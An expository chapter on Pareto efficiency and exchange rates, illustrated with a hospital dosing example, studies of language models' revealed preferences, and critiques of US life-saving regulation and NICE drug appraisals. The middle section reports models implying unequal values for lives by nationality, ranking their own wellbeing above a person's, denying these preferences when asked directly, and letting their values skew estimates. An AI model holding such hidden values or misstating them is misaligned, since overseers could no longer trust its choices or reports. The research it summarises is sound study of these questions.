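So far a single number has measured the worth of everything, and the hospital only had to maximize it. A real hospital cares about several things, such as money and harm to patients, that it may not want to combine into one number. A weaker standard still applies. An option is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative is better on one value and at least as good on all the others. An option that fails this standard is wasteful whatever the principal's priorities are. Choosing between two options that meet the standard requires an *exchange rate*, the amount of one value that the principal would give up for a unit of another.

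### Efficient parts, inefficient whole

Suppose two parts of the dosing software can injure patients. In part A, the dose calculation, the hospital can spend 10 (in thousands of dollars) and expect 4.0 injuries, or spend 11 and expect 3.9. In part B, the import of patient records, it can spend 5 and expect 6 injuries, or spend 6 and expect 4. Within each part the dearer option is also the safer one, so all four options are efficient, and a part-level check for waste would pass any of them. The combinations look different:

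| Spent on A | Spent on B | Total spent | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 5 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 6 | 17 | 7.9 |

Spending 11 and 5 costs as much as spending 10 and 6 but leads to 1.9 more injuries. Nobody who wants fewer injuries and lower costs could prefer it, however they rank those two goals.

*Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (2023) proves the converse, that an efficient whole always has efficient parts when values add across independent parts. If one part had a wasteful option, the hospital could improve the whole by replacing only that option. Checking each part for waste therefore catches some bad plans but misses others.

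Designers of route-planning software routinely deal with compromises that are efficient on each stretch of road but inefficient when the stretches are joined. For each stretch, their programs have a list of efficient compromises between two quantities to be minimized. *Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (2024) gives an example in which joining two such lists produces nine combinations, only six of which are efficient. The program has to compare the combinations with one another to find the three inefficient ones.

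### One set of weights for every part

One can avoid the bad combination without comparing combinations by giving each value a positive weight and using the same weights in every part. Money spent counts as a negative amount, so that more of every value is better. Let Wⱼ(xⱼ) be the weighted sum of everything that part j contributes if it takes option xⱼ. If the task is separable for every value, and no part's choice changes another part's options, then choosing the option with the highest Wⱼ in each part produces an efficient whole.

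To prove it, suppose some other plan y were better than x on one value and at least as good on the rest. Every weight is positive, so y would have the higher weighted total:

W₁(y₁) + … + Wₙ(yₙ) > W₁(x₁) + … + Wₙ(xₙ).

Then Wⱼ(yⱼ) > Wⱼ(xⱼ) for at least one part j. But xⱼ was the option with the highest weighted sum in part j, so no such plan exists.

The argument is close to Everett's, but here the price of a resource serves as the weight on money. In the example, the extra thousand dollars in part A avoids a tenth of an injury, so it is worth spending only if the hospital would pay at least $10,000 to avoid an injury. The extra thousand in part B avoids two injuries, so it is worth spending if the rate is above $500 per injury. A single rate below $500 gives 10 and 5, one between $500 and $10,000 gives 10 and 6, and a higher one gives 11 and 6, so no single rate gives 11 and 5.

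All the weights have to be positive. If money had no weight, a part could waste it without lowering its score. The theorem requires little else, so it doesn't guarantee a good plan. A hospital that valued an avoided injury at one dollar everywhere would have an efficient but terrible plan.

### What weighted sums miss

If the set of attainable outcomes is *convex*, meaning that any blend of two attainable outcomes is also attainable, then every efficient plan maximizes the weighted total for some common set of weights. An overseer could then treat the lack of such weights as proof of waste. The weights exist because one can lay a straight line (or a plane, with three or more values) against the set at any efficient point so that the whole set lies on one side of it. The slope of the line gives the weights, though some may be zero at the extremes. Because the weighted total is a sum over parts,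 each part must also be doing the best it can by those weights.

Without convexity, the set can have dents that no straight line touches. Suppose a hospital ward has three options for preventing falls:

| Option | Cost | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Partial programme | 6 | 5 |
| Full programme | 10 | 0 |

All three options are efficient. But the partial programme beats doing nothing only if an avoided injury is worth at least 1.2, and the full programme only if an avoided injury is worth at most 0.8, so no weight would lead to choosing it. A ward with a budget of 8 would still be right to choose it. Indivisible items cause the same problem for a common price. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that in problems built from indivisible choices, the number of efficient points that weighted sums cannot reach may grow exponentially with the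 size of the problem.

The ward could find the partial programme by limiting cost and minimising injuries within that limit. With many wards, however, somebody has to divide the limit among them, which is the allocation problem again.

Dents can matter less when there are many parts. If ten identical wards all run the partial programme, they spend 60 and expect 50 injuries. If six run the full programme and four do nothing, they spend the same 60 and expect only 40. Mixing full programmes with none across wards fills in the dent, so a choice that was efficient in each ward is wasteful across all ten. But the mix leaves patients in four wards with no protection, which many people would consider a good reason to accept the waste.

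### Inferring a rate from choices

People and AI systems rarely state their exchange rates, but their choices imply them. A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound. A hospital that spends the extra thousand dollars in part A values an avoided injury at $10,000 or more, and the figure could be $1 million. A hospital that declines to spend the extra thousand in part B values an avoided injury at $500 or less. To narrow the range, an observer needs several choices at different prices. If a hospital pays to avoid injuries at $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 each but not at $8,000 or $16,000, its rate lies between $4,000 and $8,000 per injury.

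Real choices are less tidy, so researchers usually fit a curve. If h is the harm avoided and c the cost, a common model of the probability of acceptance is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(βh − γc)).

Acceptance and refusal are equally likely when βh = γc, so the implied exchange rate is β/γ. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that recovering a trade-off in money from yes-or-no choices requires both variation in price and a fitted model.

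The observer also has to know what the chooser turned down. If the record shows only that the hospital spent 11 on the dose calculation, the observer can't infer a rate, because 11 may have been the cheapest option. And if a regulator required the safer calculation, the choice reflects the regulation rather than how much the hospital values preventing injuries.

An observer who does know the options can compare the parts. In the plan that spends 11 and 5, part A implies a rate of at least $10,000 and part B a rate of at most $500. These ranges do not overlap, so either the plan wastes money or an injury in one part counts for more than an injury in the other.

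### Utility Engineering

Language models now make many such choices for other people, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure the exchange rates that the models' answers imply. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". Each model saw each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, because some models favour a letter whatever it stands for.

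To turn these answers into numbers, they assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that it picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the means and variances to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and tested them on pairs they had held back. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, the fitted values predicted 92.0% of the held-back choices, compared with 50.3% when Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same model to random answers. More capable models were generally more coherent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

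For exchange rates they used outcomes that consist of a quantity N of some good X, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

for each good. Two quantities are equivalent when their fitted values are equal. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

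The formula gives some reason to be cautious about the size of these ratios. An exchange rate of ten requires (b₁ − b₂)/a to be about 2.3, either because the gap between the two countries is large or because a is small. When a is small, the model barely distinguishes saving ten people from saving a hundred, so even a slight preference between countries will produce an extreme exchange rate.

### Are the preferences stable?

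Later work has mostly confirmed that the choices are coherent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models with religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose, so that the choices mattered more. Coherence again rose with capability, though the paper mentions a parallel study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

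The exchange rates are much more fragile. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o compared the same countries on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, a ranking of countries appeared. Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for indifference differently. They argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter in both orders, so averaging the two orders gives an even split. This does not explain why a model that chooses "No preference" when given a neutral option shows a ranking without one. An agent that has to divide a budget, however, often has no neutral option because it must allocate the money.

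The rates also depend on how the question is worded. The original prompt asks the model which of two states of the world it prefers, without specifying what happens to the people in the option it rejects. A critic reran the published code and got a rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the critic rewrote each option to say who would be saved and who would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. The first author replied that the rewording changes the comparison the team intended, which was between states of the world, and added that the rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering. That may well have been the intention, but a principal would care about the reworded question, in which saving one group means not saving another.

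Expressing values in money does not remove the problem. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how far the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a single set of dollar values lay behind the answers, the two methods would agree, but they disagreed for every model. The best-fitting values missed by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model. People are also inconsistent about such things, and Ford and colleagues did not test any, so the results do not show that models are worse than people.

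Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something similar for financial risk. Their twelve models chose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. All were risk-averse, to different degrees, and they ranked the investments fairly consistently. But adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster note that this effect shows up in choices only when a model is close to indifferent. That is a problem for measuring exchange rates, because an observer infers them from the point of indifference.

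It is also unclear how far these preferences affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A plain appeal to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. So the preferences do not seem to work as incentives. This result is less reassuring about allocation, because an agent that divides a budget is choosing between options, much as in the original experiment, and can favour some of them without trying harder.

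An agent's values may also affect its choices through its estimates. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimate a quantity, knowing that a good cause will receive a donation if the answer falls on one side of a threshold and a bad cause will if it falls on the other. It argues that models' own values silently shape their answers. If an agent's estimates of harm shifted in the same way, its choices could imply one consistent exchange rate when calculated from those estimates, yet still favour the parts it preferred.

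### Should one rate hold everywhere?

The table at the start of this section shows the case for a single rate. A hospital that pays $10,000 to avoid an injury in one part but declines to pay $500 to avoid one in another could avoid more injuries for the same money. Objecting to putting a price on injuries is not a reason to prefer two rates, because they also put a price on injuries and leave more people hurt than a single rate would.

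Economists and philosophers also argue that someone whose choices run in a cycle can be exploited. Such a person will pay a little to swap z for y, a little more to swap y for x, and more again to swap x for z, ending up with the original item and less money. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers what this sort of argument implies about advanced AI. The argument about exploitation is less relevant here than simple waste, which can happen without anyone taking advantage of the cycle.

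Opponents of a single rate usually deny that the things in the two columns are the same. Suppose the injuries in part A would happen to patients who never agreed to try new software, and those in part B to volunteers in a trial. Someone who thinks consent matters will count them as two values, and then 10 and 6 is no longer better on everything, because it brings 0.1 more injuries to people who did not consent. The charge of inefficiency depended on adding the injuries together. But the hospital still has to defend its choice, and given these numbers it would have to argue that one injury without consent is at least as bad as twenty with it. Some people might accept that, but many who think consent is important would not.

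Fairness is harder to accommodate. In the example of the ten wards, the efficient plan protects six and leaves four unprotected. One could add equality between wards as another value, but equality depends on all the wards at once. Because it can't be measured ward by ward and summed, the theorem about common weights does not apply, and somebody has to look at the whole distribution.

Rights raise a different objection, which is that some things should not be traded at any exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints fit badly into their framework, since only an infinite value could express them. An infinite weight would also, absurdly, justify spending the entire budget to reduce the slightest chance of violating a right. It is simpler to remove the forbidden options from each part of the task first and apply common weights to what remains. The resulting plan is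 efficient among the permitted ones. This works if the right forbids particular options, such as selling patients' records, but much less well if nearly every option carries some small risk of a violation.

Finally, some philosophers hold that certain values cannot be compared at all. In a typical argument, a hospital cannot say whether a plan that protects privacy is better or worse than one that speeds up treatment. If the two plans were exactly equal, making treatment one minute faster would make the second plan better. But the hospital still cannot say which is better after that change, so these philosophers conclude that neither of the original plans is better and that they are not equal either. A critic could reply that the hospital is only unsure which plan is better, and that one minute is too little to overcome its uncertainty.

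Even if values are incomparable, the plan that spends 11 and 5 is unreasonable. Someone who cannot compare money with injuries may reasonably choose either option in part A and either option in part B, but not 11 in A and then 5 in B, because another plan costs the same and injures fewer people. They can avoid this by remembering what they chose in A and refusing any option in B that would make the combination wasteful. People or agents who handle the parts separately have no memory of the other choice, so incomparable values make it more important for someone to see the parts together.

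### Errors and judgments

Public agencies have spent very different amounts per life saved in different programmes, and such a difference could have several causes. The people in charge of two programmes may disagree about facts that better evidence can settle, such as how many injuries a thousand dollars would prevent. The options may be available only in large increments, or there may be too few choices to determine either programme's exchange rate. If neither the facts nor the options explain the difference, it reflects either a judgment or an error.

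A difference between two exchange rates is a judgment if the principal, seeing both rates side by side, would explain it by something in the parts of the task, such as who bears the harm or whether they agreed to it. It is an error if it comes from something the principal considers irrelevant, such as which team did the work or how someone worded the question. The reason should also justify the size of the difference. Wanting to protect people who did not consent might justify a ratio of two but leave a ratio of twenty mostly unexplained.

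*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tests language models in eight languages on 144 scenarios in which an action would limit a right for the sake of something like public safety or economic stability. The models accept such limits more readily during a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in ordinary times. That could be defensible, since a disaster changes what is at stake, though a principal might disagree. The models' answers also vary with the language of the question, and it is hard to think of a reason why the same restriction should be more acceptable in one language than in another.

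An overseer can often find the difference in rates without being able to tell whether it is justified. Comparing the rates requires only arithmetic and access to both parts, but someone who can speak for the principal has to decide whether consent justifies a ratio of twenty.

### Who sets the weights

Buchanan and Foster observe that no analysis can settle a conflict between goals, so a principal who delegates such a decision also hands over the authority to choose between them, perhaps without realising it. The models they tested differ in their aversion to risk, so an investor who doesn't specify an attitude to risk gets a different portfolio depending on which company's model does the work. They also show that a principal who knows the desired attitude to risk can train it into a model quite precisely, though this doesn't settle whose attitude it should be.

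Mazeika and colleagues suggest a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate until they reach a shared view. In their simulation, a language model played six citizens for each question, with age, job, income and other traits drawn from US census records, and the votes became the target for training a smaller model. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that the training works, but the tradeoffs it learned came from another language model's predictions of what Americans want. The researchers say the approach raises hard questions about who should have the authority to shape an AI system's values.

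The hospital pays for the software, so it can decide how much a good-looking interface is worth. It has less right to decide alone how much injury to accept, because patients suffer the injuries and the law usually gives them or a regulator some say. An agent that does the work has no right of its own to set either rate, but it may still have to use one, since nobody can list every trade-off in advance. It can then at least report the rate it used, so that the hospital can object without understanding the rest of the software. In this case, it would report that it spent $10,000 per injury avoided on the dose calculation and declined to spend $500 per injury avoided on the records.

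## Budgets in which each item was approved: safety rules and new medicines

Public agencies approve safety rules and medicines one at a time, and they often publish what each one costs and how much life it saves. With these figures, anyone can compare items that the agencies never had to compare when approving them. Researchers have made such comparisons on a large scale for life-saving measures in the United States and for new medicines in England. Both times they concluded that the same money could have saved much more life, and both conclusions have met serious objections.

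### 587 ways to save a life

American economists had long pointed out that money spent on the environment is not available for housing or health. In the early 1990s John Graham, then head of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, and a student, Tammy Tengs, tried to measure this tradeoff (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues collected published economic analyses of measures that reduce the risk of premature death, from vaccinations to bans on asbestos products. For each measure, they divided the net cost by the years of life saved. The original analysts had used different methods, so Tengs and colleagues set common definitions and revised the published estimates where they could. The final 587 measures ranged from some that saved more money than they cost to some that cost over $10 billion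 per year of life saved.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

The median toxin control cost nearly 150 times as much per life-year as the median medical measure. The medians alone do not show that anybody misspent money, because they count every measure equally, whatever its size, and many of the 587 measures had never been carried out. Estimating a loss also requires knowing how much the country was spending on each measure.

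### Where the 60,000 lives come from

Tengs and Graham attempted this in a book chapter in 1996. Only 185 of the measures had national figures for both cost and effect. The researchers asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each measure were actually receiving it in 1992. In *Dying Too Soon*, a 1997 report for the think tank NCPA (the National Center for Policy Analysis), Tengs explained the calculation, which has three steps:

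1. Multiply each measure's full cost and full benefit by the share of people who receive it. The sums give current spending of $21.4 billion a year and a current benefit of about 592,000 life-years.
2. Rank the measures by cost per life-year, cheapest first.
3. Fund them in that order until the $21.4 billion runs out.

The reordered spending saves about 1.23 million life-years a year, a gain of roughly 636,000 life-years, or 60,000 lives. It applies the same cut-off to all measures, funding every one that costs less than about $600,000 per life-year and none that costs more.

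In an example from Tengs, a federal rule on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Moving $45,000 from the emissions rule to screening would have covered them, adding 192 years of life and losing about three days.

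She also compared ranking by cost per life-year with other rules that officials might follow. In practice, ten of the measures together cost $210 million and saved 7,645 life-years. Every rule would have saved more with the same money: 8,999 life-years by starting with the measures that reach the most people, 8,357 by starting with those that save the most life-years, 8,367 by starting with the cheapest, and 9,325 by ranking by cost per life-year.

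Tengs and Graham also found that the country could save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less a year. That is more than the entire $21.4 billion it was spending, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant smokers to quit, save more money than they cost.

### Money that nobody was spending

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) objected first to the data. Ninety of the 185 measures were toxin controls of the kind the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would impose, and the agency had put only eleven into effect. Thirty-one were bans on particular asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of those products, and a court struck down its bans on the other 21.

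Tengs told the Senate that the calculation treated only 20 of the 185 measures as not implemented at all. At least 59 environmental controls that the EPA never imposed must therefore have been counted as partly or wholly in force. The calculation could then shift money from these controls to better measures, but if nobody was spending that money, shifting it could not have saved anyone.

Tengs answered that, according to the experts, some firms might have adopted such controls without being told to. Heinzerling thought this very unlikely for controls that cost millions of dollars per life-year, because the firm would pay while the public received the benefit. She had asked both researchers which implementation rates they assumed, and neither replied. Her position is stronger, because without the rates nobody else can check the most important step in the calculation.

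The error may still affect the total less than one would expect. The NCPA report puts spending on all the regulations in the data, environmental or not, at $4.11 billion a year and their benefit at 94,000 life-years. If none of that spending or benefit was real, the country was spending $17.3 billion, or 81% of the original sum, and saving 498,000 life-years. Because the ranking funds the best measures first, 81% of the money must save at least 81% of the 1.23 million life-years, or 994,000, so the gap would still be almost 500,000 life-years.

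That bound assumes the rest of the data are accurate, which is generous. Some measures appear more than once with very different estimates. Controlling arsenic from glass plants costs $2.3 million per life-year according to one analyst and $51 million according to another. If the ranking treats these as two measures, it can appear to save money merely by using the first analyst's estimate. Choosing the best of 185 uncertain estimates also tends to select those that are too favourable. The true gain is therefore probably smaller than the calculated one, though it is hard to say by how much.

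Heinzerling's correction also weakens Tengs's finding that a measure's cost per life-year had no bearing on whether anyone implemented it. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the original 587 were toxin controls, and no agency adopted any of the nine. Regulators had often rejected such controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. They evidently applied some ceiling, but not consistently. According to the NCPA report, the EPA adopted a rule on benzene from waste operations at $19 million per life-year, while the federal workplace safety agency considered but did not adopt a standard for electric power workers at $59,000.

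### Whose years count

Other objections concern what the researchers chose to count. Toxic chemicals cause respiratory, neurological and reproductive illness as well as death, and they damage ecosystems. A cost per life-year accounts only for the deaths, and analysts can often estimate only those from cancer. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so the omission need not favour them. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, agreed that they do, but observed that environmental controls nearly always protect both people and nature, whereas a motorcycle helmet law does nothing for an ecosystem.

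Counting years of life saved instead of lives saved gives less weight to old people. Tengs defended it as even-handed, since five more years count the same for an old person as for a young one. Heinzerling answered that the people who have only five years to gain are mostly old or sick. Both statements are true, and the dispute is over whether a public programme should try to save as many years as possible or protect each person equally, which data on costs cannot settle.

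The researchers also *discounted* future years of life at 5% a year, so that later years counted for less. If a measure saves a person of 35 who would otherwise have lived to 77, the last of the 42 years counts as 1/1.05⁴², or about an eighth of a year. The same rate applies to every measure, but it changes their ranking because cancer usually appears decades after exposure. Preventing a death thirty years from now counts less than a quarter as much as preventing one today.

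Tengs justified discounting with what economists call the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If money earns interest and a life saved later counts as much as one saved now, it is always better to invest the money and save more people later, so nobody would ever spend it. Heinzerling replied that saving lives may become more expensive in the meantime, that one cannot go back and prevent this year's pollution, and that no official would leave the money in the bank for ever. The last point is weaker than the others, because the paradox is about what a rule implies, and showing that sensible people would ignore a rule does not defend it. But the paradox does not show that 5% is the right rate. By Heinzerling's calculations elsewhere, discounting can raise the cost per life saved of toxin controls by several orders of magnitude.

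She also asked why the comparison included only programmes that save lives, when someone who wanted to save as many people as possible might start by taking money from farm subsidies, bombers or leaf blowers. Tengs thought the narrower scope made more sense scientifically. It is certainly more manageable, but it means that researchers set the "shared total" in this case. No legislature or ministry ever had $21.4 billion to divide among these 185 measures.

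### "Statistical murder"

Graham told Congress in 1995 that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder". In 1999 he cited the 60,000 lives when he testified that a smarter regulatory system could protect the public better at lower cost. In 2001 he became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

Heinzerling objected that the 60,000 deaths had little to do with regulation. More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, for example in advice to smokers. Toxin control accounted for about 5%, and shifting resources within the EPA would have produced less than 2%. Graham had also described an EPA "standard" for chloroform from paper mills that cost $99 billion per life-year, but the agency never proposed one.

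Tengs largely agreed about the EPA, and told the Senate that the papers "are simply not focussed on the EPA". In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002) she restated the claim more modestly, saying that moving resources from less to more cost-effective measures would save additional lives for the same money. Her own 1997 figures give some support to Graham's broader complaint. They imply that reallocating the $4.11 billion among regulations alone would save 117,000 more life-years each year, more than doubling the benefit. But this gain is less than a fifth of the total, and it comes from the part of the data with the doubtful implementation rates.

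Graham later argued in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that weighing costs against benefits can also protect valuable safety rules, and that it did so while he was in the White House from 2001 to 2006. He may be right, but the 60,000 figure still does not measure the cost of regulation.

### New medicines in England

The English case avoids several of these problems. The National Health Service (NHS) has a limited budget, so there is a real shared total. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new drugs for the NHS, and the drugs NICE recommends do reach patients.

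NICE measures health in *quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year at half that quality as 0.5, and death as 0. If a treatment adds two years at a quality of 0.7 and raises the quality of three earlier years from 0.6 to 0.8, it yields 1.4 + 0.6 = 2 QALYs. QALYs therefore include non-fatal illness, which Tengs and Graham left out. NICE divides a drug's extra cost over standard care by its extra QALYs. During the period studied, it generally accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and since 2009 it had allowed up to £50,000 for some treatments at the end of life.

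In *Population-health impact of new drugs* (2024), Naci, Murphy and colleagues examined 183 drugs that NICE recommended in 339 separate appraisals between 2000 and 2020. They took the health gain and extra cost per patient from NICE's documents, then estimated the number of patients from sales, usual doses and length of treatment. Nearly 20 million patients received the drugs and gained about 3.75 million QALYs, an average of ten weeks of full health each. The extra cost was £75.1 billion.

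Earlier research on NHS spending suggested that existing services produce one QALY for about £15,000, a figure that the health department itself uses. The rest is division:

£75.1 billion ÷ £15,000 ≈ 5.0 million QALYs forgone

3.75 million − 5.0 million = −1.25 million QALYs

The loss varied widely between areas. The last column of this table shows the cost divided by the QALYs gained, and the row for other areas is the remainder.

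| Type of drug | Extra cost (£ billion) | QALYs gained (million) | QALYs forgone (million) | Net (million) | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | 25.7 | 1.10 | 1.71 | −0.61 | £23,400 |
| Cancer | 22.7 | 0.64 | 1.51 | −0.87 | £35,500 |
| Heart and circulation | 16.0 | 0.97 | 1.07 | −0.10 | £16,500 |
| All other areas | 10.7 | 1.04 | 0.71 | +0.33 | £10,300 |
| Total | 75.1 | 3.75 | 5.00 | −1.25 | £20,000 |

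Cancer drugs cost less in total than immunology drugs but account for most of the loss. Drugs against infections had a median cost of only about £6,500 per QALY.

### How a drug can pass and still cost health

Let a drug add q QALYs per patient at an extra cost of c, and let h be what the health service pays for a QALY elsewhere. The net effect on health is

q − c/h = q(1 − r/h), where r = c/q is the drug's cost per QALY.

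This is negative whenever r is greater than h, but NICE compares r with its own threshold. If the threshold is £30,000 and h is £15,000, any drug that costs between £15,000 and £30,000 per QALY can be approved even though it reduces the nation's health. A drug that costs £12,000 per patient and adds half a QALY costs £24,000 per QALY and would probably be approved. But £12,000 spent on existing services would have produced 0.8 QALYs, so each patient treated causes a net loss of 0.3 QALYs.

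In Naci and colleagues' data, 233 of the 339 appraisals had a negative net effect. The drugs did help the patients who took them, and NICE made no arithmetical mistake, but its threshold undervalues the NHS's money. A threshold of £30,000 per QALY treats a pound as worth 1/30,000 of a QALY, although existing services could produce twice that with it. A common threshold would make new drugs compete with hip operations and community nursing on equal terms. Because the drugs are held to a lower standard than everything else, they receive too much of the budget.

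Manufacturers can also use the threshold to work out how much they can charge. The median cost per QALY of the approved drugs rose from about £21,500 in 2000–04 to about £28,600 in 2015–20, close to the top of the normal range. Companies may simply have been developing more expensive kinds of drug, but a seller who knows the highest acceptable price has little reason to ask for much less.

NICE meant to take opportunity cost into account, as it says in its principles. But it had no empirical basis for its cost-effectiveness threshold range, and the range did not change with the NHS budget or with what other services could achieve. In practice, NICE used it to check each medicine separately, not the budget as a whole.

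Some of the loss may be deliberate. NICE gives extra weight to patients with greater unmet needs, and a principal who shares that view would accept fewer QALYs in total. In 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. If £15,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, 2.88 QALYs are lost for each one gained, so the decision is right only if a QALY for these patients is worth at least 2.88 QALYs for others. Naci and colleagues cite surveys and interviews that found no public support for such a preference, and point out that the patients who lose out may be just as ill. They propose stating the ratio in each recommendation, which would at least let people see what they are being asked to accept.

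### How firm is the £15,000?

The result depends on h, the amount existing services spend to produce a QALY. The drugs cost £75.1 billion and produced 3.75 million QALYs, an average of just over £20,000 each, so they improved the nation's health if h is higher than that and harmed it if h is lower. If h were £30,000, the NHS would have given up only 2.5 million QALYs, and the loss of 1.25 million would become a gain of the same size.

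The evidence for £15,000 comes from studies of how changes in NHS spending affected health. The early studies estimated effects on years of life lost to disease but had no direct evidence about quality of life, so researchers relied on assumptions, and later on expert judgement, for that part. Naci and colleagues consider the figure robust and cite several studies that support it. It is certainly better founded than NICE's range, but the net loss would disappear if the figure were only a third too low.

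The pharmaceutical industry opposes a lower threshold because it would reduce prices and profits, which the industry argues would weaken the incentive to develop new drugs. The 3.75 million QALYs do not include any gained by, for example, a patient in 2040 from a drug that today's profits paid for. Naci and colleagues agree that the NHS has to balance innovation against other care, but cite work suggesting that for most products the right price would be at or below the level implied by £15,000 per QALY. England is also a small part of the world market, so it is hard to say how many future drugs depend on what the NHS pays.

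Another defence of high prices is that they are temporary, because cheap copies appear when patents expire. Only 35 of the 183 drugs had cheap copies by 2020, and the total remained negative even when the researchers assumed a 90% price cut for those drugs. This does not fully answer the objection, because more than half of the appraisals date from 2015 or later, so the study leaves out most of the years when those drugs would be cheap.

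The study also leaves out rebates that companies paid to the government. Rebates would have had to cut the extra cost by a quarter, from £75.1 billion to about £56 billion, to bring the total to zero, and Naci and colleagues think that rebates in this period were too low to make much difference. Missing data may matter more. NICE withholds many figures as commercially confidential and refused a freedom of information request for some of them, so the researchers had to fill gaps from other sources.

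Some errors probably run the other way. When a NICE committee gave several estimates of a drug's cost per QALY, the study used the lowest. Many cancer drugs had not been shown to extend survival when NICE approved them, and NICE often assumed a benefit in its models from indirect signs such as tumour growth. The study also left out £1.3 billion that England spent through a special fund for cancer drugs.

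### A higher threshold

Naci and colleagues wanted the threshold to move down towards £15,000. A 2024 agreement between the government and the industry had committed NICE to keeping it unchanged until 2029. But in December 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement on medicines that included raising NICE's normal range to £25,000–35,000 per QALY. NICE expected this to let it recommend three to five more medicines, or new uses of medicines, each year.

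That number applies only to the drugs that would otherwise have failed. At £35,000 per QALY, £1 billion spent on such drugs produces about 29,000 QALYs. If existing services produce a QALY for every £15,000 spent, the same sum would have produced about 67,000 there, so the net loss is about 38,000 QALYs per £1 billion. If they need £30,000 per QALY, the net loss is about 5,000.

Drugs that would have passed anyway could matter more, since their makers can now ask for a higher price. Suppose a drug adds one QALY and its price rises from £30,000 to £35,000. The patient gains nothing from the extra £5,000, and someone else loses a third of a QALY. How often this happens depends on negotiations that are mostly confidential. The government may also judge that the agreement brings trade or investment benefits that QALYs don't measure. If it gives the NHS new money to cover the cost, the loss falls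 on taxpayers or other public services.

### Where freed money would go

If the EPA had repealed its rule on phosphorus plants, the owners would have saved $2.8 million a year, and none of it would have gone to screening newborns. Tengs's calculation adds up costs to society without distinguishing who pays. That is the right way to measure waste, but it doesn't show how to recover the money. Congress could have taxed the plants to fund the screening, but it could also have funded the screening without taxing the plants or repealing the rule. The comparison shows that the screening was an excellent use of $45,000, but it is much weaker evidence that the emissions rule kept the screening from being funded.

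The English money is easier to trace, because a drug bill that the NHS must pay leaves less for its other services. The comparison is also less demanding, because Naci and colleagues compare drug spending with what the NHS ordinarily gets for its money, while Tengs and Graham compare actual spending with the best possible use of the money, which no government achieves. If NICE had rejected a drug at £30,000 per QALY, the NHS could have gained more health by spending the savings as it ordinarily does.

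Even so, £15,000 is an average over many hospitals and clinics. One might have spent its share on vaccinations and another on covering a deficit, and no record identifies the patients who went without care. Naci and colleagues call for research on how local decision-makers find the money for a new drug. Until that research is done, the 5 million QALYs are a prediction about what the NHS would have done with the money.

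## Risk divided among many steps

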